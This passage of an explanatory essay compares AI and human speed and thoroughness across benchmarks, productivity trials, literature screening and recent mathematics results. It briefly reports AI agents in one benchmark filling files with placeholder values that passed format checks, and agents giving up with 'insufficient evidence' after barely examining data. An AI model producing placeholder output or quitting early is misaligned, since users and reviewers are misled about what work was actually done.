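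Further speedups require faster review, and the obvious approach is to have another AI system do it. GDPval's automated grader agreed with human experts in 66% of comparisons, almost as often as the experts agreed with each other (71%). This is only modest evidence that a person could skip the review, because choosing the better of two reports is easier than finding an invented number in one of them.

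The speedup of 1.12 may have been too low even in 2025, because the calculation treats all work that failed to beat a professional's as useless. When other experts reviewed the GPT-5 work that had lost, they rated only about 29% of it bad or catastrophic. They considered most of the rest acceptable but weaker than the professional's, and some of it better. If an employer would take anything acceptable, w rises to about 0.82 and the speedup to about 2.2. The calculation also leaves out the time spent reviewing the professional's own work, which many employers would do anyway.

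Rare but serious mistakes reduce the benefit of this speed, and average time savings do not account for them. The experts rated about 3% of the GPT-5 work that lost in their comparisons as catastrophic, a category that includes wrong diagnoses and advice to commit fraud.

### The cost of explaining the task

The GDPval prompts spelled out what the professionals wanted. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut them to 42% of their length on average, GPT-5 did worse, mostly because it struggled to work out the missing context. At work, someone has to write down that context, which takes time.

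*Buildrix* (Jiang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested six models from Anthropic and OpenAI as agents on eight projects that building engineers had already completed, such as forecasting a building's occupancy or modelling a heat pump. The agents averaged 9 minutes per run, while the engineers reported spending 8 to 160 hours per project. Based on that average, the agents were about 50 times faster on the shortest project and more than 1,000 times faster on the longest. The quality was similar, with the agents averaging 78 out of 100 and the engineers 84.

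However, those results came from detailed requests. Each engineer first described the task as if assigning it to a colleague. An AI reviewer then asked about whatever was unclear, and the engineer answered until the inputs, output format and scoring were settled. This took a median of 65 minutes. On the seven tasks where the researchers could compare the two versions, the agents succeeded 5% of the time with the original request and 76% with the detailed one. In most of the failures on the original requests, the engineering was reasonable but the output was in a form the scoring could not use, such as one combined file instead of the required seven daily ones.

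Adding the 65 minutes reduces the speedup from about 50 to 6.5 on an eight-hour project, and to 130 on a 160-hour project. 21% of the runs with detailed requests also failed. If the engineer had to redo those projects from scratch, the speedup would be 2.7 for the short project and 4.6 for the long one, not counting time for review.

The review would have to be careful, because in one task that required downloading weather data, nine runs filled their files with placeholder values that passed the format checks. The human times are also less reliable than the agents', since the engineers reported their own hours and only completed projects could enter the benchmark. With eight tasks, the exact multiples deserve little weight. The large effect of the request is more convincing, because it appeared in all six models.

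### Developers working with AI

GDPval's speedups come from a calculation, and no expert actually worked in the way it assumes. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has run trials in which people did use AI for their normal work. (METR is better known for its time horizon, which measures how long a task AI can complete and not how fast it works.)

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their projects for five years on average. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, averaging two hours each, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then decided at random whether to allow AI for each task. When AI was allowed, most programmers used an editor called Cursor with the Claude models of the time.

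Tasks done with AI took 19% longer. The programmers had expected them to take 24% less time, and after finishing the study they still believed that AI had saved them 20% of their time. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted time savings of nearly 40%.

Even if the models had answered instantly, the jobs would have taken about 14% longer than without AI, because the programmers spent only about 4% of their time waiting for output. They accepted fewer than 44% of the models' suggestions and spent 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output. The programmers were also very hard to help because they knew their code well, the projects averaged more than a million lines, and much of what mattered about the projects was not written down. Becker and colleagues expected better results on small new projects or unfamiliar code.

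In the study by Wang and colleagues, freelancers who used AI for single steps worked 24.3% faster than those who used none, while those who had it do the whole task were 17.7% slower, largely because they had to check and debug the result. Nobody assigned the freelancers to these groups, though, and less skilled ones may have been more likely to hand over the whole task.

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with newer AI tools. METR (2026) reported in February that tasks done with AI took 18% less time for 10 programmers from the first trial and 4% less for 47 new ones. The confidence intervals run from 38% less to 9% more for the first group and from 15% less to 9% more for the second, so both include zero.

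METR considers these results unreliable and probably too low, because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back jobs that they did not want to do without AI. One described avoiding jobs that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without, which would have shown a tenfold speedup. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the data and found a 6% speedup overall and 12% on jobs where the programmers had expected AI to help a lot. That fits METR's explanation, but the reanalysis cannot include the jobs that nobody submitted.

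People's own estimates are much higher. METR (2026) surveyed 349 programmers, researchers and other technical workers between February and April 2026, and the median answer was that AI made them three times as fast. The median answer for how much more valuable AI made their work was lower, at 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording of the question. One reason for the difference is that people use AI for things they would not otherwise have bothered to do. For example, a researcher might take an hour instead of a week to build an interactive dashboard that the project may hardly need.

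Even the lower numbers may be too high. The first trial showed that programmers can misjudge the effect of AI by about 40 percentage points. METR looked closely at seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could find public work by two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the gain. Tools have improved a great deal since the first trial, and programmers probably do work faster with them now. How much faster is unclear, because the cleanest measurement still comes from that trial.

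### Many copies at once

In the second trial, some programmers ran several agents at once and worked on something else while they waited, so they could not say how long any one job had taken.

Suppose each job needs 10 minutes of a programmer's attention and 40 minutes of an agent's time. She finishes a job every 50 minutes with one agent, and every 10 minutes with five agents on staggered schedules. Her throughput rises fivefold, but each job still takes 50 minutes from start to finish. A sixth agent would add nothing, because five already take up all her attention.

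Running copies of an AI system in parallel shortens a single job if the job splits into independent parts. According to StartupTalky, the payments company Stripe said in a testimonial in Anthropic's launch post for Claude Fable 5 that a migration of 50 million lines of code took one day. Stripe estimated that a team would have needed more than two months by hand. That makes the AI at least 60 times as fast in calendar time, although the comparison relies on a satisfied customer's estimate.

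One copy of the model cannot have rewritten all that code. At 69 tokens a second, it would produce about 6 million tokens in a day, or one token for every eight lines. Either most lines needed no change or many copies worked at the same time, and probably both were true. Migrations suit many copies because much of the code can be converted in separate pieces. But tracking down a fault in 20 steps, where each step depends on the result of the one before, takes about as long with a thousand copies as with one.

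Amdahl's law also limits the speedup of whole projects. Dubach (2026) puts writing code at 25% to 35% of software development. If the share is 30%, even instant coding makes the project only 1.4 times as fast.

Review limits throughput in the same way. A thousand copies of GPT-5 could do a thousand GDPval tasks in under five minutes. One expert would then need about 1,800 hours to review the results and another 4,100 to redo the 610 she rejected. Doing all thousand tasks herself would take 6,700 hours. A thousand copies would therefore make her 1.14 times as fast as she would be alone, compared with 1.12 times for one copy.

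## Are AI systems more thorough than people?

AI systems sort through a fixed set of documents about as thoroughly as a trained person working alone, and in one large study they were clearly more thorough. They do much worse when the material is scattered and the result has to be complete, although a single person often fails at that too. Few studies compare people and AI on the same material, and those that do use models older than today's best.

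### What to measure

Recall is the share of relevant items that a system finds, and precision is the share of the items it reports that are relevant. In the earlier lease example, the agent found 17 of 20 conflicting clauses, so its recall was 85%. If it had listed 34 clauses to get those 17, its precision would have been 50%. Either number is easy to inflate alone. For example, listing every clause in the file guarantees a recall of 100%. Checking and consistency, the other parts of thoroughness, need separate tests.

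Measuring recall requires knowing how many relevant items exist. When an AI system searches software for security flaws, nobody knows the total unless testers planted the flaws themselves or count only known ones. Finding many new flaws is impressive, but it does not show how many the system missed.

The amount of text a system reads does not measure how thorough it is. In *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review*, Figalová, Huestegge and Böckler-Raettig (2026) gave the same 1,131 titles and abstracts to two groups of human screeners and seven AI runs. Recall, the share of relevant records identified, ranged from 66.1% to 83.9% across the nine.

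### Reviewing the scientific literature

A systematic review tries to collect every study relevant to a question. Researchers screen titles and abstracts, read the full text of the remaining studies, and extract the data. If they wrongly discard a study at the first step, it is usually left out of the review.

In Figalová and colleagues' review of research on the social meaning of gaze, the lead reviewer screened all the records alone, and four trained psychology students divided the same records among themselves. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 also screened the records, working in batches. After reading the full texts, the researchers judged 316 papers eligible. The lead reviewer had found 262 of them (82.9%), the students 260, and GPT-5.4 261. Among the papers whose full text the researchers read, about 60% of those the lead reviewer had kept were eligible, compared with 56% of those GPT-5.4 had kept.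 Screening took the lead reviewer almost 20 hours and GPT-5.4 about 75 minutes.

GPT-5.4 found only 66.8% of the eligible papers when it received all the records at once. These figures probably all overstate true recall, because the researchers read only papers that at least one of four screening procedures had selected, and so did not count eligible papers that all four missed.

*Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* (Cao, 2025), a larger study, presented an AI system called otto-SR, which ran on GPT-4.1 and o3-mini according to the UBC Wiki. It screened 32,357 citations from five reviews with a recall of 96.7%, compared with 81.7% for graduate-level researchers. Recall was measured against the original reviews' final decisions.

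The study reports specificity, the share of irrelevant citations correctly rejected, instead of precision. Specificity was 97.9% for otto-SR and 98.1% for the human researchers. Because relevant studies are rare, most of the citations kept can be irrelevant even when specificity is this high. If one citation in 100 is relevant, then out of 10,000 citations otto-SR would keep 97 of the 100 relevant ones and 208 irrelevant ones, for a precision of 32%. The researchers would keep 82 relevant and 188 irrelevant ones, for a precision of 30%. In this example, otto-SR's higher recall would not lower its precision below the researchers'.

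otto-SR also extracted data more accurately, getting 93.1% of 4,495 data points right, compared with 79.7% for people. Adjudicators settled the correct values without knowing where each answer came from. The human figure may seem low, but extraction is error-prone. In *Leveraging Large Language Models for Systematic Literature Review of Disease Spread Models* (2026), pairs of trained reviewers who worked independently through 536 papers agreed only 74% of the time. If both members of a pair were equally accurate and never made the same mistake, each would have been right about 86% of the time.

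AI systems do not always have higher recall than people. *What level of automation is "good enough"?* (Li, Mathrani and Susnjak, 2026) tested three older and mostly small models on data extraction and found high precision but poor recall, because the models left out key information. Customised prompts raised recall by up to 15%.

Cao's team then used otto-SR to redo and update 12 reviews from Cochrane, a leading publisher of medical reviews. According to the revised abstract of *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models*, otto-SR found 114 eligible studies, compared with 64 in the original reviews. Two reviews gained a statistically significant result and one lost it. Two people checked every discrepancy, so the extra studies are probably eligible, but some may have been published after the original reviews.

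An earlier abstract said that the two days otto-SR needed for this represented about 12 work-years, and a conference version called its performance "superhuman". The revised abstract contains neither claim. At the pace of Figalová's lead reviewer, screening the 146,276 citations would take one person about 2,500 hours, or 1.2 working years, and twice that with the usual two screeners. Reading, extraction and analysis would have to account for the other nine or ten years. The 12-year figure seems more likely to come from allowing one year for each of the 12 reviews.

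These results come from the system's own developers. Lai, Sousa-Pinto and colleagues, in *Large language models for systematic reviews were reported to perform well*, found that studies in this area tend to report good performance but rarely verifiable safeguards. (Cao is one of the co-authors.)

### Complete lists from the web

*WideSearch* (Wong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested agents that had to find the records themselves, whereas a systematic review starts with a fixed set. In each of the 200 tasks, the agent has to build a complete table of facts from the web. One task is to list every concert Taylor Swift gave on tour between January 2010 and May 2025, with the date, tour name, country, city and venue, and the correct table has 533 rows.

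The best system, a team of agents running on OpenAI's o3, got 5.1% of the tables entirely right, while people working alone got 20%. The human figure is based on only 20 tasks, so it represents four perfect tables. Participants could take as long as they liked and use any tool, including AI assistants, so the result doesn't show how well people do without AI.

People also did better when answers could earn partial credit. On single cells of the table, people had an F1 score of 82.4% and the o3 team 57.3%. F1 combines precision *P* and recall *R* as 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), so it is high only if both are high. The agents' recall was well below their precision, so they erred mainly by leaving things out. An automated grader scored the answers and agreed with human graders about 98% of the time.

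Wong and colleagues add that several people who check each other's work can get close to 100%. The claim is partly circular, because this kind of cross-checking also produced the answer key.

Newer models find far more of the items. On *Ko-WideSearch* (2026), a Korean version of WideSearch with 228 tables, GPT-5.5 had an F1 score of 92.8% for identifying which items belong in a table and 53.7% for entire rows. It got only 19.3% of the tables completely right. That is close to the 20% people got on WideSearch, but the questions are different and no one tested people on the Korean set.

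### The arithmetic of completeness

A system can be right about nearly every item and still rarely produce a flawless result. If a system gets each item right with probability *p* and its errors are independent, it gets all *n* items right with probability *pⁿ*. At 98% accuracy, it would complete a 50-item task flawlessly about 36% of the time (0.98⁵⁰). The concert table has 2,665 cells, so even a system that gets 99.9% of cells right would produce a perfect table only about 7% of the time.

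The formula assumes that errors occur at random. If they cluster in a few hard tasks, the system completes more of the other tasks without error. In the extreme case, a system with 98% accuracy gets everything wrong in 2% of tasks and nothing wrong in the rest.

Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark* has 120 legal tasks. Similar public tasks include reviewing a company's contracts for clauses that matter if the company changes owners. The best system, OpenAI's Astra for Law 6.2, met 94.4% of the criteria but fully completed only 20.8% of the tasks. If errors were independent, those rates would be consistent with about 27 criteria per task.

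Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 met more of the criteria (96.0%) but completed only 8.9% of the tasks. It averaged 1.68 serious hallucinations per task, meaning false statements that would mislead a reader about something substantive, and a task with even one doesn't count as completed. Three AI models graded the work. There was no human baseline, so these scores can't be used to judge whether lawyers would have been more thorough.

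The lowest completion rate comes from AA-Briefcase, which imitates office projects that last several weeks. Artificial Analysis' *Announcing AA-Briefcase* (2026) describes 91 tasks that industry experts developed. The tasks are based on nearly 2,000 files, including exports with 25,000 Slack messages and more than 3,500 emails, some of which contradict each other. Claude Fable 5, the best model at the time, met every criterion on about three tasks (3%). On 31 tasks, no model scored above 50%.

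Weaker models often overlooked relevant files or handed in something unusable. According to The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work*, stronger models failed less visibly because they met the obvious requirements but missed details that emerge only from combining several sources. These models passed about 55% of the checks that needed only the prompt, but about 40% of those that needed five or more files.

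Later models do better. In July 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5* (2026) put Opus 5 ahead of Fable 5 by 146 Elo points, mainly because Opus 5 met more of the criteria and analysed the material better. By early December, Claude Sonnet 5.5 led the leaderboard in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Briefcase v1.1* with 1811 points, 158 more than Opus 5. Elo scores rate models against one another, so they do not translate into a share of tasks completed. Again there is no human baseline, and a consultant with the same files and a few hours might also miss something on most of the tasks.

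### Checking the work

It is hard to tell from the result whether a system checked its work, but its actions offer some evidence. On AA-Briefcase, Fable 5 looked at images of its own output and other files about 21 times per task. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did so about once every ten tasks and often submitted files it had never looked at. Models that looked more often also produced better presentations, but they were stronger in general, so the extra checking may not be the cause.

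A more direct test is to plant an error that a careful worker would catch. In *EarthRecord*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents how the land at various sites had changed over four decades of satellite images. They also made a second version of 22 questions with altered data, in most cases by scaling one satellite's readings by up to 20%. The agents could have caught every alteration by comparing the data with readings from other satellites. But 53.5% of the answers that had been right with the original data became wrong and matched the altered data.

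Search results can mislead models in a similar way. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026), four models answered 90 questions, once from memory and once with search results that could contain a wrong answer. When a model had been right from memory and then saw the wrong answer, it switched in 33% to 40% of cases. A model's memory is often out of date, so some deference to search results is sensible, but a thorough researcher would look for a second source when memory and search results disagree.

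Some agents also stop too early. On EarthRecord questions that required mapping what was on the ground, three OpenAI models answered "insufficient evidence" in 46% to 67% of their runs. In those runs they typically took two or three actions and usually did not look at any images. When they did attempt an answer, they were right 85% to 98% of the time.

### When a second run helps

Repeating a task can make up for poor checking, but only if the second run makes different mistakes. Suppose each run of the 50-item task makes errors on 2% of items, independently of other runs. If the errors are omissions, two runs both miss the same item only 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.04% of the time, and their combined list is complete in 98% of tasks. If the errors are wrong entries, a majority vote among three runs reduces the error rate to about 0.12% per item, and 94% of tasks have no errors.

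Repeating the task doesn't remove errors that affect every run, such as those caused by an illegible scan or a misunderstanding built into the model. If half of the errors are of this kind, accuracy can't exceed 99% per item, and the chance of a flawless result can't exceed about 60%.

Figalová and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 twice with the same instructions, so their results show how much the two runs' errors overlap. The table's second column shows how many eligible papers both members of a pair would have missed if their errors had been independent.

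| Pair | Missed by both if independent | Actually missed by both | Share of records kept for full reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead reviewer and student team | 10 | 6 | 57.2% |
| Lead reviewer and GPT-5.4 | 9 | 9 | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 | 13 | 21 | 72.5% |
| GPT-5.4 run twice | 9 | 40 | 48.5% |

Running GPT-5.4 a second time raised recall only from 82.6% to 87.3%, because the two runs missed mostly the same papers. The lead reviewer and the students together reached 98.1%. The second opinion was valuable because they disagreed more often, agreeing on only 72.8% of the records, compared with 91.7% for the two GPT-5.4 runs. Adding Gemini 3 helped more than rerunning GPT-5.4, but left far more papers to read in full. The lead reviewer and GPT-5.4 together reached 97.2% with almost the same reading load as the all-human pair, and would have saved the students' 27 hours of screening.

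Overlapping errors also explain why some models are so consistent. Artificial Analysis' *AA-AnalystAgent Benchmark* runs each of its 80 spreadsheet tasks five times. GPT-6.2 Astra solved 62.5% of them on all five attempts, the best result for consistency, although it scores at most 70.5% on a single attempt. If every task were equally hard and the errors independent, it would have solved only about 17% all five times. Instead, it tends to fail the same tasks every time, so asking again seldom helps.

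Inkling 2 Mini, a model from Thinking Machines, is less predictable. It solves 71.0% of the tasks on a single attempt and 91.3% at least once in five. Repeating a task with such a model is worthwhile, provided the user can tell which answer is right. Repetition is less useful on WideSearch, where o3's team of agents produced a perfect table at least once in four tries for 9.5% of the tasks, because a user who could recognise the perfect table would have little need for the agents.

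### Six months of research in a day

Claims that an AI system does months of research in a day are about both speed and thoroughness. The best documented of these claims is about Kosmos, a system from Edison Scientific. A scientist gives Kosmos a dataset and a research goal. Many agents then spend up to 12 hours analysing the data, searching the literature and proposing hypotheses. In an average run, the agents read 1,500 papers and execute 42,000 lines of code. Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (*Kosmos*, 2025) estimated in two ways how long a person would need to do the same work.

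The first estimate counts activities. It allows 15 minutes for each of the 1,500 papers and two hours for each of 166 data analyses:

(1,500 × 0.25 hours + 166 × 2 hours) ÷ 174 working hours a month = 4.1 months

More than half of the estimate is reading time. If Kosmos had read another 1,500 papers that added nothing to its findings, the estimate would have risen to 6.2 months. A human expert might have read only 100 well-chosen papers, which would cut the estimate to about two months.

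The six-month figure comes from the second estimate, a poll of seven scientists who had tried Kosmos. They supplied the research goals, received the results and guessed how long they would have needed to reach the same conclusions. The average guess was 6.14 months. Nobody timed the work, and the programmers in METR's first trial badly misjudged even tasks they had finished themselves. Rodriques and Hinks (2025), who announced Kosmos for the company, call such estimates "intrinsically suspect". They also point to three findings that Kosmos reproduced after scientists had made them independently. Each had taken the scientists about four months, but Rodriques and Hinks acknowledge that they do not know how much of that time went into the finding itself.

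Outside experts checked 102 statements from three Kosmos reports against their own analyses or the literature and could support 79.4% of them. The rate was 85.5% for statements based on data analysis and 82.1% for those from the literature, but only 57.9% for interpretations of results (consistent with 11 out of 19). Mitchener and colleagues suggest that Kosmos tends to treat statistically significant results as scientifically valuable. The overall figure makes Kosmos look somewhat better than it is, because interpretations are what a scientist would most want from six months of work.

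A Kosmos run produces three or four accounts of discoveries with about 25 claims each. If 20.6% of the claims are wrong, a scientist has to find 15 to 21 false ones per run. Every claim links to the code or paper behind it, which helps, but neither estimate subtracts the time spent checking. The accuracy evaluation also measured only something like precision, because nobody counted the important findings that Kosmos missed in the data. The nearest thing to a test of recall is a dataset on cooled mouse brains, where 9 of the 15 substances that Kosmos ranked highest matched those in the scientists' own analysis.

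Edison Scientific's *Accelerating Science at Scale* presents the estimate as fact, stating that Kosmos can do six months of research in a day "with 80% reproducibility". The 80% is presumably the share of statements that the experts could support. It does not mean that a second run would give the same results 80% of the time. Mitchener and colleagues warn that separate runs may arrive at different discoveries, so Rodriques and Hinks often run Kosmos several times on the same question.

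## In which intellectual fields are AI systems furthest ahead?

AI systems are furthest ahead in board games, where no person has a realistic chance against the best programs in normal play. Mathematics probably comes next. In 2026, AI systems settled problems that specialists had failed to solve for decades, but the size of their lead in mathematics is much harder to measure. In both fields a computer can easily check a result, because a game has a winner and a formal proof either passes the checker or fails. Developers can therefore train a system on enormous numbers of attempts.

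### Chess and Go

Chess federations use the Elo system, which turns the difference between two players' ratings into a predicted result. If one player's rating is *d* points higher, that player's expected score per game is

E = 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400))

A win counts as 1, a draw as 0.5 and a loss as 0. Players with equal ratings each have an expected score of 0.5, and every 400 points of rating difference multiplies the higher-rated player's odds by ten.

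Magnus Carlsen's peak of 2882 is the highest chess rating any person has reached, and computer rating lists put the strongest chess programs a little above 3,600. The gap of about 750 points gives the program an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(−750/400)), or 98.7%. In 100 games, Carlsen at his best could expect 1.3 points, which might mean two or three draws and no wins.

That prediction is an extrapolation, because engines get their ratings mostly by playing other engines, and the connection to the human scale depends on games that people played against much weaker programs. Suppose an old program beat the best humans at odds of 10 to 1, and a modern engine beats the old program at 7.5 to 1. The Elo system multiplies these odds and predicts that the modern engine would beat the humans, who never played it, at 75 to 1. This works only if strength is a single quantity that counts equally against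 every opponent. A person who played only for draws, for example, might do better or worse than the formula predicts. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and engines have become far stronger since, so the uncertainty is only about how far ahead they are.

The assumption can fail badly in Go. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, by four games to one in 2016, and later programs were stronger. Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. It won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, yet it lost to human amateurs. No Elo rating fits this program, because the rating would have to be above KataGo's and below an amateur's.

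The attacking program won by letting KataGo surround one of its groups with a large ring of stones, then slowly surrounding the ring. KataGo treated the ring as safe until it was too late to save it. People can learn this tactic too. The Financial Times reported in 2023 that Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the paper's co-authors, beat KataGo in 14 of 15 games without a computer's help during play.

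Tseng and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. They trained KataGo on hand-made examples of the trick, put it through repeated rounds of attack and retraining, and replaced its neural network with one of a different design. Some of these defences stopped the attacks that were already known. But newly trained attackers beat all three defended versions, mostly with other forms of the same encircling trick. The best Go programs are therefore far ahead of people who play normal Go, but can lose to a much weaker player who knows where to push. (It took another program to find the weakness in the first place.)

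### Contests with a top mark

Contests are useful for comparison because people and AI systems attempt the same problems. At the 2025 finals of the ICPC, the leading programming contest for university teams, OpenAI's system solved all 12 problems and the best human team solved 11, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest* (2025). In July 2026, AI systems from the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu got full marks at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students, according to AFP's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest* (2026). NDTV's *AI Just Solved One Of World's Toughest School Math Test Perfectly* (2026) reports that 7 of the 666 human contestants also got full marks.

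The two systems matched the top 1% of contestants at the Olympiad, but the results can't show whether they were any better than those seven students, because a system that could have solved much harder problems would have received the same mark. Likewise, OpenAI solved one more problem than that team at the ICPC, which was the smallest possible lead, and a contest with 30 problems might have produced a much larger one.

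Benchmarks reach their ceilings in the same way. On the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, OpenAI reports 83.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 97.6% for GPT-6 Astra, so the next model can gain at most 2.4 points, however much better it is. Attention has moved to unsolved problems partly because they have no such ceiling.

### Problems that people had not solved

One early claim that AI had solved open problems in mathematics was wrong. In October 2025, an OpenAI vice president announced that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. Landymore, in *OpenAI Researcher Forced to Delete “Embarrassing” Tweet Claiming Huge Breakthrough*, reports that the model had only found existing solutions in the literature. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists the problems, explained that "open" on the site meant only that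 he did not know of a solution.

In May 2026, an OpenAI model produced a new result on a well-known Erdős problem about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős had conjectured in 1946 that a slightly skewed square grid was close to the best arrangement. The model found a better one using algebraic number theory, a field that seemed to have little to do with the question. Nine outside mathematicians checked and shortened the proof. According to The Decoder's *The first AI proof worthy of math's top journal landed*, one of them, Bloom, said that a person would have had to spend serious time on the problem, bet against Erdős, think of translating his construction into other number systems, and know a specialised theory well enough to do it. Bloom credited the AI with great patience and familiarity with a vast range of techniques. By his account, the AI's lead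 came more from thoroughness than from an idea no person could have had.

Larger results followed in the autumn:

- **Local smoothing.** In 1991, Christopher Sogge conjectured that when waves focus very strongly, they do so only briefly. An OpenAI model proved this in every dimension on 18 October, and a Lean version was ready the next day. The proof also settles the Kakeya conjecture, about how little space a thin pencil needs to point in every direction, and Stein's restriction conjecture, another central problem of analysis.
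- **The Riemann hypothesis.** It states that all the important zeros of a certain function, the zeta function, lie on a single line, which limits how irregularly prime numbers can be spaced. The November proof by Levent Alpöge and Claude also covers a generalised version, which the Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating considers vastly more important.
- **Linear programming.** This means finding the best plan when every cost and limit is a simple sum, such as the cheapest way to ship goods from several warehouses. Efficient methods existed, but the number of arithmetic steps they needed could grow with the number of digits in the data. On 24 November, OpenAI released an efficient algorithm without that dependence, called a strongly polynomial algorithm. Sophie Huiberts (2026), in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, counts this among the two big open problems in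 optimisation. OpenAI's AI solved the other one as well.
- **Invariant subspaces.** An operator is a rule that turns vectors into other vectors. The question was whether every bounded operator on an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space, the kind of space used in quantum mechanics, keeps some smaller closed subspace within itself, apart from the trivial one that contains only zero. On 2 December, Anthropic posted a counterexample, so the answer is no. The paper is five pages long.

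The human contribution varies a great deal. For local smoothing, people had already settled important cases. Larry Guth, Hong Wang and Ruixiang Zhang proved the two-dimensional version in 2019 (IT之家, *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题*, 2026). Wang and Joshua Zahl then proved the Kakeya conjecture in three dimensions, which a colleague called a once-in-a-century result (Quanta Magazine, *‘Once in a Century’ Proof Settles Math’s Kakeya Conjecture*, 2025). The model's main new device was an auxiliary differential equation.

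Alpöge contributed much more directly to the Riemann proof. In the note that thezvi quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, he describes combining two very different ideas that worked together in a simplified setting and steering Claude towards the real situation it resembled. From there, he writes, Claude "far outpaced" him. *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (Techno-Science, 2026) reports that he does not yet understand all the arguments. An internal Anthropic model found the counterexample for the invariant subspace problem, and the company's researchers confirmed it, according to *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (2026), on the blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras. OpenAI also presented the linear programming algorithm as the work of AI, though it followed decades of human research on the problem.

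AI has also settled a historical question in cryptography. Widely used American standards for encryption and digital signatures rely on elliptic curves that the National Security Agency (NSA) generated from seed numbers it never explained. Some people suspected that the agency had picked seeds that gave it a backdoor. Human searchers followed an NSA employee's recollection that the seeds came from a joke phrase. *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how a Claude model found in under half an hour that the seeds came from an ordinary random number generator started from the clock, which makes a backdoor much less plausible. Filippo Valsorda, who had offered a bounty for the answer three years earlier, reproduced the result.

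### Better mathematicians, or faster ones?

The content of the proofs is better evidence of a lead in quality than the age of the problems, because patience or wide knowledge of existing methods may be enough to solve an old problem.

The clearest comparison is between two results about the zeta function. On 6 October, OpenAI released a proof that the function has no zeros beyond a certain boundary, a partial result known as the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. Mathematicians had previously ruled out zeros in only a thin sliver of the region in question, and the new proof ruled them out in a quarter of it. Keating told the Hindustan Times, in *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*, that he had never expected to see this in his lifetime. But the proof used many ideas that people had already toyed with, and Keating thought people might have lacked the courage, foresight or mental capacity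 to put them together. At first glance, the proof of the full hypothesis seemed to him to have "completely different ingredients". James Maynard, also at Oxford, thought it too early to say how much of it was new theory rather than existing technique.

Claude's explanation of the Riemann proof in ordinary language was more than 250,000 pages long, and Alpöge decided not to release it. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London said that people know the proof is correct but don't know what it is. Mathematicians may need months or years to find out.

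People can rely on a proof that nobody can read if a computer can check it, which is also why checkable proofs matter for overseeing AI. But Lean guarantees only that the formal statement follows, so someone still has to make sure that it is the statement people cared about. The groups that certified the Riemann proof checked this too, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). OpenAI was less careful in September, when its model solved the Navier-Stokes problem of whether the equations for fluid flow can break down. Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge and his team found that the Lean proof did not match the paper published with it. Hansen thinks the Lean version does solve the problem, and OpenAI says the model may have found two different proofs, as the Hindustan Times reports in *OpenAI’s approach to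 mathematics does not add up* (2026).

Proving theorems is also only part of a mathematician's job. In The New Indian Express' *An AI-yo moment for mathematics*, Fields Medal winner Terence Tao said that people had learned "almost nothing mathematically" from the Riemann proof, and compared the method to strip-mining. Mathematicians made similar complaints about the 166-page Navier-Stokes paper in NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), although one of them expected the paper to be useful after serious rewriting. AI systems clearly lead in finding proofs of stated problems, but it is not yet known whether they also lead in building the concepts that make the next problems easier.

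### From decades to a multiple

Three of these results have the dates needed to calculate the ratio of the time the problem was open to the time the AI system took.

| Problem | Starting point | Time the AI effort took | Resulting ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navier-Stokes | became a prize problem in 2000 | a week at most | about 1,400 |
| Riemann hypothesis | 1859 | about six weeks | about 1,500 |
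| Elliptic-curve seeds | standard adopted in 2000 | under half an hour | more than 450,000 |

By this measure, tracing the seeds was 300 times as impressive as proving the Riemann hypothesis, a conclusion nobody believes. The ratio also depends on the starting date. For the seeds, it falls to about 50,000 when counted from Valsorda's bounty instead of from the standard.

How long a problem has stayed open is a poor measure of how much work people have done on it. Most mathematicians never worked on the Riemann hypothesis, though a few spent much of their careers on it. Andrew Sutherland of MIT told Scientific American that experts and students may spend less time on a problem once it has a reputation for being hard. He expects language models to find easy solutions to more supposedly hard problems.

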